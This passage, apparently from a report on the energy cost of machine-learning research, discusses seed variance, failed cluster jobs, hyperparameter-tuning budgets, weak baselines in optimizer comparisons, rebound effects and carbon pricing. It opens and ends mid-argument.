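At a correlation of 0.8, a paired comparison needs four runs of each method instead of 16. In the 3-billion-weight test, the baseline's score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the gain varied by only 0.2. By these figures, pairing would cut the number of runs to about a seventh, though three seeds are too few for a firm estimate.

Pairing also lets researchers rule out small effects. With three paired seeds, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* ruled out that one change to the method improved loss by more than 0.005. Without pairing, detecting a difference that small would have taken more than 40 runs per method if the runs had varied as much as those of the 300-million-weight models.

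It doesn't make every measurement conclusive. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, the effect of the artificial sequences ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across the three seeds, so even its direction was unclear.

A team can also vary several sources of randomness at once. If every run shares the same settings from one search, or the same data split, the runs have some of their luck in common, and averaging can't remove it. When the scores have a correlation of ρ for this reason, the variance of the average over k runs is:

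s² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

If the results of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average of even 100 runs is no more precise than the average of two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that repeats that changed only the starting weights were never worth more than about two fully independent runs, however many they did. When they also varied the data split, data order and other random choices, the repeats were worth between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task.

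Fully independent repeats need a new hyperparameter search each time. On these tasks, 100 of them took 1,070 hours of computing, while one search followed by 100 varied runs took 21 hours, or 51 times less. Few teams would have repeated the search 100 times, so the practical saving is smaller. Varying every random choice uses the same energy as the common practice of changing only the starting weights, but gives more information. Teams can also combine this with pairing by changing all the random choices from one pair to the next and keeping them the same within each pair.

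For large models, researchers can repeat a small version to learn how much results vary. Training a model with 1% of the compute of the larger Olmo 3 run would use about 14 MWh, so ten repeats would use about 140 MWh. The spread may change with size, but a gain that disappears when the seed changes on the small model is a poor reason to start a large run. Researchers can also repeat only the result that matters most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* bases its main results on single runs and repeats only the configuration that its conclusions rely on most.

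Using more test questions can also replace some repeated training runs. On a test with 250 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. With 10,000 questions, this falls to 0.4 points. Answering the extra questions takes far less energy than training another large model, although it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

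The choice of summary score also affects how many runs are needed. Agarwal's team recommends the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all scores. The median across games ignores much of the data, and a few games with extreme scores can dominate the ordinary mean. With the median, the team needed 25 runs to confirm a 25% improvement and 100 runs to confirm a 10% improvement. They needed fewer with the interquartile mean. That can save a lot of energy, since five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU-days.

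Longer training sometimes reduces the spread between seeds. The music models stopped training when their score had not improved for 10 passes through the data, so some runs stopped too soon. Waiting for 30 passes improved the average result and greatly reduced the spread, but used 2.3 times as much energy. Averaging runs instead would take four times the energy to halve the standard deviation.

### How much energy failed jobs use

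Failed jobs are common on shared computing clusters. *GPUAlert* (2026) puts the failure rate at roughly two in five jobs on large clusters in regular use. In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of a cluster with Nvidia A100 and H100 processors, about a quarter of jobs did not succeed.

Failure rates are a poor guide to energy use. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) analyzed a Japanese project that adapted large language models for medical use on 800 H100 GPUs. In that project, 16.9% of jobs failed, but they used only 0.3% of GPU time because most failed early. Jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of all jobs but used 73.3% of GPU time.

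Cancelled jobs used 73.5% of GPU time, but not all of that time was wasted. According to Konishi and colleagues, researchers often set a high limit on the number of training steps and stop the run once it converges or becomes unproductive. The log can therefore list a run as cancelled whether it succeeded, was useless, or was interrupted by a hardware fault.

The time limits that users set can also cut off useful work. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of 7,399 jobs on a shared GPU cluster, found that many reached their time limit before finishing. If such a job has not saved its state, the user has to restart it from the beginning.

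A run with wrong settings can waste more energy than one that crashes, because it may continue for days before anyone notices. This probably explains part of the gap between the 0.3% in the Japanese project and the 10% of Moshi's compute that went to failed runs. Moshi's figure includes runs that finished but performed badly.

### A replication that used 53 times the energy of its best model

The developers of the Band-Split RNN, the network in the music study, had published some code for the model but not the complete code for preparing data, training and evaluation. Magron and colleagues therefore had to rebuild these parts from the paper, which left some choices unclear. For example, the paper said that training stopped when the best result had not improved for 10 passes, but not how to measure that result.

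The whole project used an estimated 24.2 MWh, 53 times as much as training its best model. All the models in the published results together used 3 MWh. The other 21 MWh or so, almost 90% of the total, went to early prototypes, failed attempts, variants the team left out of the paper, and running the trained models.

The team's best model still didn't match the original paper's result, scoring 7.87 dB on average compared with 8.24 dB. The team's closest reconstruction of the original scored 7.42 dB.

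Missing code was only one cause of the repeated runs. The researchers acknowledge that their programming mistakes led to interrupted and redundant runs. They also tested new ways of generating training data, partly to close the gap with the original. Their computing platform could not separate the energy used for each purpose. With the complete code and settings, they could have trained the model once for less than 0.5 MWh, so better sharing could have saved at most about 23.7 MWh. The actual saving would have been smaller because they would have made some mistakes and tried some variants anyway.

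### Needless reruns in recommender research

In *Green Recommender Systems*, Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy used in research on programs that suggest products, films or music. They reviewed 79 conference papers and measured typical experiments with a plug-in power meter. Training and testing one model once on one dataset took 0.45 kWh on average. A typical paper from 2023 compared 7 models on 3 datasets with 16 settings each, which comes to 336 runs and 151 kWh.

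That figure is for experiments that all work the first time. Wegmeth and colleagues asked developers of recommender software and other practitioners how much energy a paper uses in total compared with one clean pass through its experiments. The median answer was 40 times as much, or about 6 MWh per paper. Answers ranged from 5 to 300 times as much (0.8 to 45 MWh).

These were guesses, and the overhead included useful work such as prototypes and ablations as well as bugs and crashes. The study treats the factor of 40 as evidence of substantial waste, but it cannot show how much of the overhead was avoidable. It plausibly suggests that some runs are wasted because researchers may find it quicker to rerun a failed experiment than to write checks that would prevent the failure, especially when they don't pay for the electricity.

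### What prevention could save

Debugging on small models is the easiest remedy. Running Moshi's debugging tests at a tenth of the size would have saved roughly 175 of the about 200 MWh they used. López-Rauhut and colleagues also suggest debugging on lower-power machines, since most bugs show up without the most advanced hardware. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025), a guide to experiments on algorithms, recommends finding bugs on easy test problems before committing to large ones.

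An automatic check before launch can catch other mistakes. It might load the data, train for a few steps, save the model and restart it. If the check uses 0.1% of the energy of a full run, it saves energy overall when it prevents more than one wasted run in a thousand. It would have saved little in the Japanese project, where all failed jobs together used 0.3% of GPU time.

Runs with wrong settings offer a larger saving because they last longer. López-Rauhut and colleagues advise taking particular care when starting runs of more than about one GPU-month and monitoring them closely. Kyutai would have saved about 250 MWh by stopping every failed run halfway through.

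A monitor can also alert researchers when a job fails. *GPUAlert* describes one that adds three milliseconds to each job and needs no changes to the training code. The alert saves energy if the GPUs would otherwise stay reserved but idle until someone noticed the failure. On clusters that release the GPUs as soon as a job ends, it mainly saves researchers' time.

Saving the state of training is essential for long runs on many GPUs, because one faulty processor can stop the whole job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days of pretraining on 504 GPUs, about one every three days. Without a saved state, a run would have to start again after each failure, and if failures occurred at random at that rate, each attempt would have about a one in 24 million chance of lasting 55 days.

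When a job saves its state regularly, each failure wastes, on average, half the time between saves. If all 17 failures had stopped the job, it would have lost 0.6% of its computing time with hourly saves and 15% with daily saves. Larger clusters fail more often, so they need more frequent saves. At the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 23 minutes, close to a published estimate of 30 minutes. With a failure every half hour on average, only about one hour in seven would pass without one, so hourly saves would be nearly useless.

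Researchers who keep better records can also avoid retraining a model when, for example, a reviewer asks for a measurement they didn't make. Eimer and colleagues recommend saving trained models, their predictions and details of computing use so that researchers can calculate new measures later.

Sharing records of finished runs lets other teams avoid repeating them. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing set of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Researchers can now use these models to study how much the seed matters without training their own. The models were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

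Code sharing has become much more common, at least in recommender research. Wegmeth and colleagues found that 3% of papers at the field's main conference shared code in 2013, 62% in 2023 and 76% in 2024, though three of the 2023 repositories were empty or unreachable. The music study shows that partial code may not be enough, because training details can matter as much as the model.

Researchers rarely publish experiments that didn't work, so other teams may repeat them. Nobody has measured how much energy this wastes. The potential saving from publishing failures is probably largest for new kinds of model. Kyutai's early exploration for Moshi used about 1.25 GWh, and another laboratory could avoid part of that if it knew which designs had failed and why.

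## What is lost when tuning is cut

Skipping a trial saves energy, but that trial might have led to better settings. If all trials are the same size, running half as many uses half as much energy. The loss in quality is harder to estimate than the energy saved because it depends on how many trials the team has already run, and most of the improvement usually comes from the first few.

### The expected best score

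Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived a formula for the best score a team can expect from n trials of random search. The best of n scores is no higher than some value v only if all n scores are no higher than v. The trials are independent, so the probability of this is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, where V is the score of a single trial. Subtracting the probability that all n scores are below v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results gives:

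expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

A team that has finished a random search can estimate P(V ≤ v) as the share of its trials that scored v or less. It can then plot the expected best score for every smaller budget without training any more models.

Suppose five trials scored 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The average, 75, is the expected score of a single trial. The formula gives 77.1 for the best of two trials and 79.1 for the best of five.

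*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that these estimates are slightly too low. The formula works as if trials were drawn at random from the list and the same one could be drawn twice. Tang and colleagues instead average the best score over all groups of n different trials, which gives 77.6 for two trials and 80 for five.

The original formula's error can change which method looks better. In one test with 25 recorded trials, the formula on average ranked a simple network above a better LSTM for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. An unbiased estimate can still be far off when a team has recorded few trials, so Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues later compared such formulas by variance and total error as well as bias in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*.

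### Diminishing returns

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score rises more and more slowly as trials are added. The table gives it in standard deviations of the scores across trials and assumes that each trial uses 14 MWh, about 1% of the energy of the larger Olmo 3 model's main pretraining run.

| Trials | Energy | Expected best, above the average trial | Loss from halving the number of trials |
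|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 GWh | 1.54 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.4 GWh | 2.51 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 14 GWh | 3.24 | 0.20 |

Going from 10 to 100 trials improves quality by 0.97 standard deviations and uses another 1.3 GWh. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73 standard deviations and uses another 12.6 GWh. Halving the 1,000-trial search would save 7 GWh and lose 0.20 standard deviations. Halving the 10-trial search would save a hundredth as much energy and lose almost twice as much quality, so a team that needs to save energy should cut its largest searches first.

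Returns from extra trials diminish even faster when scores have a ceiling. If scores are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, the best of 10 trials falls short of the highest value by 9% of the range on average. The best of 100 falls short by 1%, so further trials can add almost nothing.

Part of the apparent gain may also be luck, because a search selects for lucky random seeds as well as good settings. If luck accounts for half the variance in the scores, the best of 100 trials scores 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its settings account for only about 1.25 of that.

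In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) measured how much limited tuning hurts performance on two small language models and two small image models. They tried 23 configurations for each optimizer, then calculated how much worse than the best of the 23 a team would have done by trying only a random subset. They judged each configuration by its validation loss averaged over the whole run.

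| Configurations tried | Search energy saved | Shortfall with AdamW | Shortfall with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 78% | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 57% | 0.09% | 0.67% |

The energy savings assume that every configuration uses the same amount of energy. With five trials, AdamW lost little, but Muon lost four times as much. The shortfalls might be larger in a less well-chosen search, since Akhtar and colleagues added 11 of the 23 configurations after an initial grid, to extend and check its range. The models had at most 34 million weights, so the percentages may not apply to large models.

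### When the budget decides the winner

Which of two methods scores higher can depend on the tuning budget, and a plot of score against budget can show this. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network on classifying sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 trials, and the network did better beyond that. After 50 trials, the best scores were 40.5% for the network and 39.8% for logistic regression.

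The two models used different amounts of energy per trial. A trial of the network took 39 seconds on a GPU, while a trial of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor. The network needed 16 trials, or about ten minutes, to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%. All 50 trials of logistic regression took less than a minute and a half and produced a better model. Logistic regression therefore stayed ahead for longer when measured by time, and probably by energy, than when measured by number of trials.

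In another test, the best way to represent words depended on the time available for tuning. With less than two hours, simple word vectors were best. With about six hours to a day, it was best to add a pretrained language model and leave its weights unchanged. With a larger budget, such as ten days, training that model further was best. An earlier study had recommended leaving the weights unchanged, which was right only for the middle range of budgets.

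Readers can account for such differences only if papers report the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language technology conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched.

Some comparisons remain valid even when the methods had different tuning budgets. If the winning method was tuned less than its rival, tuning it more would not reverse the result. If it was tuned more, its lead could come from the method itself, the extra tuning or both.

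### Progress that disappears with better tuning

Unequal tuning can make two equally good methods look different. If scores follow the normal distribution above, a researcher who gives a new method 100 trials and an old one 10 should expect the new method's best score to be about one standard deviation higher, even if the method is no better.

Researchers have known for years that uneven tuning can distort comparisons between methods. Dodge and colleagues cite work on language models by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) as evidence that more intensive tuning alone can improve results. They also cite Lucic and colleagues' 2018 comparison of image generators, one of several studies that found no clear winner among supposedly improved methods. In 2019, a team claimed that LAMB, a new optimizer, was better than Adam for training BERT with very large batches. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*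 (2021) reports that properly tuned Adam beat the published results for both optimizers.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much tuning it would take to reproduce the scores in a paper that introduced a new model for comparing sentences. The simplest baseline needed about 2 trials to match its reported score, while the new model needed about 20. With a large budget, every model scored substantially higher than the paper had reported. These estimates depend on the ranges Dodge's team searched, because the paper did not describe its tuning.

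Weak baselines are still common in 2026. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compares the scores papers report for existing methods with the best published scores for those methods. On one dataset, 29.6% of the reported scores were lower than the best published ones. In 38.5% of cases, using the best published score would have closed at least half the gap between the older method and the leading one.

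Baselines can also be weak because researchers use them in ways their creators did not intend. The Well is a collection of physics simulations for testing models that predict how physical systems change. Its creators published example results from models with little or no tuning, but later papers treated these as serious benchmarks. Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues tuned one of the example models separately for each task in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), keeping the original limit of 12 hours per run. The tuned model beat both published versions of that type of model on 15 of 17 tasks, and on one task its error was at least 75 times lower.

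Pincha and colleagues tried tens of configurations per task. Thirty full-length runs for each of the 17 tasks would take about 6,100 GPU-hours, or 7.7 MWh based on the Olmo 3 power figures. That is little energy for a baseline that many teams can share. Pincha and colleagues trained each chosen configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to luck, but a 75-fold difference is too large to explain that way.

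### The disputed gains from new optimizers

Developers of new optimizers have often claimed that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and Hall found that the best were 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast, and they attribute many of the higher claims to weak baselines. Several papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

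Using the same settings for both optimizers doesn't make a comparison fair, because each may need different ones. In these tests, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and Hall therefore tuned every optimizer separately. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. The SOAP paper had also tuned its baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to the new results.

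Even careful tuning can mislead if the training setup is flawed. The original experiments on another optimizer, Sophia, used a tuned learning rate for AdamW, but the code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made a lower rate look best. Using properly shuffled data, Wen and Hall found no significant advantage for Sophia on models below 500 million weights.

Poor tuning can also hide real progress. When Qiu and colleagues adjusted Muon's learning rate and weight decay using a rule that works for AdamW instead of one derived for Muon, Muon's advantage on the largest model fell from about 1.4 times to below 1.1.

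Tests on much larger models also suggest that part of the gain is real. Wen and Hall's fitted curves predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. But in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) found that both Muon and SOAP beat AdamW on models with 8 to 72 billion weights. They used far more data and batches of up to 100 million tokens, at which AdamW performed worse. Their results are therefore good evidence of a gain in large-scale training with such batches, but they do not confirm the original claims of a twofold speed-up.

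### How false progress wastes energy

Cutting tuning first wastes energy in the experiments themselves. If better settings let AdamW reach the same loss twice as fast, every run with the old settings uses up to twice as much energy as it needs. A few more trials on a small model would have saved energy here.

Other teams may then adopt the new method because they expect more than it can deliver. Suppose a developer plans a 1.4 GWh run with AdamW and first uses 280 MWh to test and tune a new optimizer.

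| Actual speed-up | Energy saved in the final run | Net result after testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 700 MWh | saves 420 MWh |
| 1.4 times | 400 MWh | saves 120 MWh |
| 1.1 times | 127 MWh | loses 153 MWh |

With a speedup of 1.1 times, the developer would need to use the optimizer for three such runs to save energy overall. If twenty teams each used 280 MWh to test a method that turned out to have no advantage, together they would waste 5.6 GWh, four times the energy of the planned run.

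Training in fewer steps may also not save energy. In tests by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon always reached a lower loss than AdamW from the same data, but a basic implementation of Muon processed data less than half as fast. AdamW did better when both trained language models for the same amount of time. Better code greatly reduces this slowdown, and Wen and Hall cite evidence that Muon's extra computation can be below 10%.

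High claims can persist after tests have corrected them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives Muon's claimed advantage as roughly a factor of two, and lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers have adopted it. Muon's advantage seems to be real, so these developers may well have saved energy, but switching to Muon probably won't halve a training bill.

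### Whether researchers run too many ablations or too few

López-Rauhut and colleagues question how many compute-heavy ablations a paper needs, since ablations and safety analyses took 11% of Moshi's compute. They recommend smaller ablations and ask reviewers to consider how much compute the experiments they expect will use.

Others think the field tests too little. Wen and Hall write that fair and rigorous tuning is still the exception in optimizer research. Eimer and colleagues advise researchers to measure what each new component contributes and to give baselines the same attention as the new method. But they warn that running as many benchmarks as possible for its own sake does not improve understanding.

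Both sides have a good case because they have very different experiments in mind. Moshi's ablation runs averaged around 4,000 GPU-hours each. Training a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens takes about 1.4 hours on an H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed. Twenty such runs, enough to find a good learning rate for a baseline, would use less than 1% of the GPU time of one average Moshi ablation. Researchers could therefore correct many weak baselines and still use less energy on experiments if they also ran some of their largest ablations on smaller models.

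An ablation can also save energy later. If a component adds 5% to the energy of a training run and an ablation shows that it does nothing, every team that leaves it out saves that 5%. If the ablation used 10% as much energy as a full run, two such runs without the component save as much energy as the ablation used. These savings depend on other teams reading the result and training similar models, which is more likely for a standard design than for an unusual one.

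### What experiments provide besides a better score

The expected-best formula measures only the score that the search maximizes. A team that used it to decide what to cut would give no weight to checking whether a model gives dangerous answers, fails for some groups of users or stops working on unfamiliar data. Safety analyses and robustness checks therefore need a separate budget. How much energy Moshi's safety analyses used is unknown, because the published figures combine them with ablations.

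Many safety tests only run a finished model, which takes far less energy than training another one. Some have to use the full-size model because a smaller one may not have the same abilities. Cutting safety tests would usually save little energy and could leave a serious fault undetected until after release.

Further checks can also reverse a conclusion about quality. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that Muon consistently gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. In fine-tuning tests of how well the models learned a new task without forgetting what they already knew, Muon did better after pretraining on 2.4 billion tokens, but AdamW did better at larger data budgets. A team that skipped these tests would have chosen the wrong optimizer for fine-tuning at the larger budgets, however thoroughly it had tuned pretraining.

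### Who can afford to be thorough

In 2019, Dodge and colleagues were concerned about the growing gap between the compute used for some prominent results and the compute most researchers had. If each trial takes 100 GPU-hours, a search with 100 trials takes about half a day on 800 GPUs but 52 days on eight. The laboratory with 800 GPUs can get a better score through tuning alone, and a reviewer who asks for another full set of experiments may delay the laboratory with eight by months.

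Emissions from training competitive models can rise quickly even in fields where models are smaller. *The carbon footprint of artificial intelligence in materials science* (2023) compared networks published between 2016 and 2022. Their prediction error fell by 28%, while the emissions from training them rose by nearly 15,000%. These figures compare successive designs, not trials in a search, but they show a similar pattern of diminishing returns.

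Checking other people's claims takes compute too. The optimizer studies by Wen and Hall and by Qiu and colleagues both relied on a Google program that gives researchers access to TPUs. If independent tests depend on such support, the companies that provide it have some influence over which claims anyone can check.

Hardware can affect which optimizer performs best. A team led by Semenov ranked Muon below the optimizer Mars, which had done worse than Muon in Wen and Hall's tests. Wen and Hall think this was largely because the other team used smaller batches, which suit a machine with a few GPUs. Both rankings could be right for the hardware used, so the best method for a large cluster may not be the best for a small laboratory's machines.

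Plots of score against budget make comparisons fairer to small laboratories. A team that can run only 10 trials can show that its method is better at that budget, and this helps readers with little compute. López-Rauhut and colleagues also support this kind of evaluation, partly because it separates the merit of a method from the effect of a larger budget.

### Working rules

The first rule is to fix the tuning budget before seeing any results, and to publish it with the number of trials and the ranges searched. Otherwise, researchers may keep tuning the new method until it outperforms the others. GPU-hours or kilowatt-hours are better units for the budget than trials when one method takes longer to train than another.

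Giving every method in a comparison, including the baseline, the same tuning budget is a good starting point but not always fair. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) gave every method the same standard tuning, and RelGNN scored nearly 450 points below its developers' own results on the Elo scale, which rates methods by how often they beat each other. The authors suspect that the budget was too small for RelGNN's very large number of possible settings, though differences in their version of the code may have contributed. Plotting score against budget helps detect when a budget is too small, because a curve still rising steeply at the end means the comparison is unfinished.

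Most tuning should take place on small models, with a few larger tests to check that the ranking holds. Wen and Hall found that as models grew, only four hyperparameters needed retuning for AdamW, and only the learning rate for Muon. They tuned these at smaller sizes and fitted a formula to predict the best values for a model with 1.2 billion weights. A full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the predicted settings. Teams can save a lot of energy by not retuning the other hyperparameters.

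Finally, a team should stop when the expected gain from another trial falls below a threshold chosen in advance. If the only aim is to save energy, the threshold follows from the size of the final run. Suppose the final run takes 1.4 GWh and the loss varies between trials with a standard deviation of 1%. Qiu and colleagues' conversion equates a 1% lower loss with about 20% of the run's compute, or 280 MWh. A trial that takes 14 MWh is therefore worthwhile only if it is expected to improve the best result by at least 0.05 standard deviations. With normally distributed scores, the tenth trial adds 0.054 and the eleventh 0.048, so the team should stop after ten. If each trial took a tenth as much energy, or if ten final runs used the same settings, the team should continue to about 75 trials.

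## Whether fewer experiments lower total energy use

A team that stops a search after ten trials instead of 75 uses less electricity for that search. Total electricity use falls only if the chips the team no longer needs then draw less power. That depends on who controls the chips and who else wants to use them.

### Rented chips and full clusters

If a team that rents GPUs by the hour ends a search 1,000 GPU-hours early, the energy saved depends on what happens to the GPUs next. With the Olmo 3 parameters, those hours would have used about 1,250 kWh. If nobody else rents the GPUs, they still draw some power while idle. Morrison and colleagues measured 130 to 220 watts for mostly idle GPUs in reinforcement learning, compared with about 600 for a busy GPU. At that level, stopping early would save 63% to 78% of the GPUs' electricity, and switching the machines off would save nearly all of it.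 If another customer rents the GPUs straight away, stopping early saves no energy immediately, though the provider may buy fewer GPUs later if demand stays lower.

When a laboratory has its own cluster, a more efficient search method usually doesn't lower its electricity use, because other experiments are waiting for the GPUs. Running 10,000 H100s all year takes about 110 GWh. If searches occupy 40% of the cluster and a better method halves their compute, 2,000 GPUs become free. The laboratory then starts its next experiments sooner and gets more results from the same 110 GWh. To use less electricity, it would have to switch off the 2,000 GPUs or buy 2,000 fewer next time, which would save about 22 GWh a year.

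Companies can also use freed chips for work other than research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by moving compute away from research. In their hypothetical company, research on more capable models falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The company runs far fewer experiments, but its chips stay in use.

If a laboratory buys fewer chips, someone else may buy them instead. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so there are many other buyers. While manufacturers can sell every chip they make, one laboratory buying fewer mostly changes who uses the chips. It reduces total energy use more when chips are plentiful and buyers are short of money or power.

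### The rebound effect

The rebound effect is the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in which more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because coal power became worth using for more purposes. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires both greater efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people buy noticeably more when the price falls.

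The size of the rebound depends on how elastic demand is. If the number of experiments is proportional to the cost of one experiment raised to the power −ε, total energy changes as:

total energy ∝ (energy per experiment)^(1 − ε)

The table shows what happens when a better method halves both the energy and the cost of each experiment.

| Elasticity ε | Number of experiments | Total energy | Share of the expected saving lost |
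|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | −50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | 41% |
| 1 | +100% | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | 183% |

A rebound can therefore be large without cancelling the whole saving. For example, people drive more when each mile costs less, but if the rebound is small, total fuel use still falls (Michigan Public, 2025). Only the last row of the table shows a Jevons paradox, in which efficiency raises total use.

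There is no good measurement of ε for AI research, but a simple model suggests a value. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a laboratory with a fixed budget makes the fastest progress by spending 45% of it on compute, however efficient its experiments are. If a method halves the compute per experiment, the laboratory therefore buys as many GPU-hours as before. Its electricity use stays the same, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1, and its progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. If faster progress attracts more investment, the budget grows and electricity use rises. However, the exponents are assumptions, and the result would differ if labor and compute were harder to substitute for each other.

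### What the evidence shows about rebound

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue that more efficient AI could well increase total resource use. They reject Patterson and colleagues' prediction that the carbon footprint of training would plateau and then shrink. As evidence, they point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though its chips had become more efficient. Data centers' average PUE has also fallen while their total energy use has risen.

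These trends are what a strong rebound would produce, but they don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Companies also bought more GPUs because AI products had become popular and investors were willing to pay for larger models. To measure a rebound, researchers would need to estimate how many GPUs companies would have bought if efficiency had not improved. Total energy use might have been even higher without the improvements.

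Luccioni and colleagues discuss an important counterexample. Koomey and Masanet showed that forecasts of runaway computer energy use during the dot-com boom failed to come true, partly because forecasters missed large gains in data center efficiency. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues estimated in 2020 that computing in the world's data centers grew by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use grew by only about 6%. Efficiency gains offset nearly all the growth. Luccioni and colleagues reply that AI need not follow the same path, and data center electricity use has grown much faster since 2018.

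None of this evidence is about experiments alone. GPU shipments and data center totals combine research with serving users, for which demand may be much less elastic. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has little reason to ask for more of them when each answer takes less energy, but a research team can nearly always run another ablation or make its next model larger. It is therefore reasonable to assume a rebound near 100% for experiments at a well-funded laboratory, at least until the cluster changes size. A university group with a fixed set of questions for one paper might have hardly any rebound.

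### What laboratories pay for

Laboratories have a strong reason to avoid wasted runs because they pay for the chips and power. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of Moshi's compute, or about 450,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $900,000.

This incentive becomes much weaker once a laboratory has bought or leased its cluster. With the Olmo 3 parameters, a GPU-hour uses 1.25 kWh, which costs about 10 cents at an electricity price of 8 cents per kWh. The other $1.90 of the hourly cost pays mostly for hardware and buildings, and the laboratory can't recover it by leaving the GPU idle. An experiment is therefore worth running if its expected value is more than 10 cents per GPU-hour, unless a better experiment could use the GPU.

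Finishing a search sooner often matters more than saving money or energy. For example, a search might take four weeks and 50,000 GPU-hours if each round of trials builds on the last, or one week and 150,000 GPU-hours if the team runs all the trials at once. The faster search would cost $200,000 more and use 125 MWh more. A company that expects its next model to earn $1 million a day would still choose it, because releasing the model three weeks earlier would bring in $21 million.

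Laboratories don't bear the full cost of their emissions. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of CO2 at about $190. At that rate, one GPU-hour in the Olmo 3 data center, which emits 0.416 kg of CO2, causes about 8 cents of damage, or 4% of a $2 rental price. Data centers also have local effects. Luccioni and colleagues report that those in Loudoun County use a quarter of Virginia's energy and put the supply under extreme strain.

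### What a carbon price would change

A carbon price would make companies pay for these emissions, but it would add little to the cost of an experiment. The table uses the emissions per GPU-hour estimated for Olmo 3 in Texas and for Moshi in France and Poland.

| Carbon price per tonne | Added cost per GPU-hour, Texas | France | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.1 cents | 0.3 cents | 4.9 cents |
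| $100 | 4.2 cents | 0.7 cents | 9.8 cents |
| $200 | 8.3 cents | 1.3 cents | 20 cents |

A carbon price of $100 per tonne would raise the cost of a $2 GPU-hour in Texas by 2%. If the price elasticity of demand were 1, laboratories would use about 2% fewer GPU-hours. Raising the price of a GPU-hour by 10% would take a carbon price of about $480 per tonne. A laboratory that wants results quickly would hardly notice a 2% increase.

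A carbon price would cut emissions per experiment more than the number of experiments, because it would have a much larger effect on the choice of electricity. A price of $100 per ton of CO2 adds 3.3 cents to the 8-cent price of a kWh in Texas, a rise of about 40%. For the 10,000-GPU cluster, that is $3.6 million a year, compared with about $0.5 million on French electricity. A data center company would therefore have good reason to build where power is cleaner or to pay for new solar and wind farms.

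Companies can also price carbon internally, which Computer Architecture Today recommends as a way to make the environmental impact of computing visible to each part of a business. Charging research teams the full cost of their GPU-hours would give them a much stronger reason to drop weak experiments than a carbon price alone. At $2 per GPU-hour, the charge would be almost 50 times the carbon cost in Texas at $100 per tonne. But if the company then gave the freed hours to other teams, its electricity use would stay the same.

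### Searches that make a finished model more efficient

More experiments can lower total energy use if they produce a model that uses less electricity to answer each request. The search pays for itself after a certain number of queries:

queries to break even = energy used by the search ÷ energy saved per query

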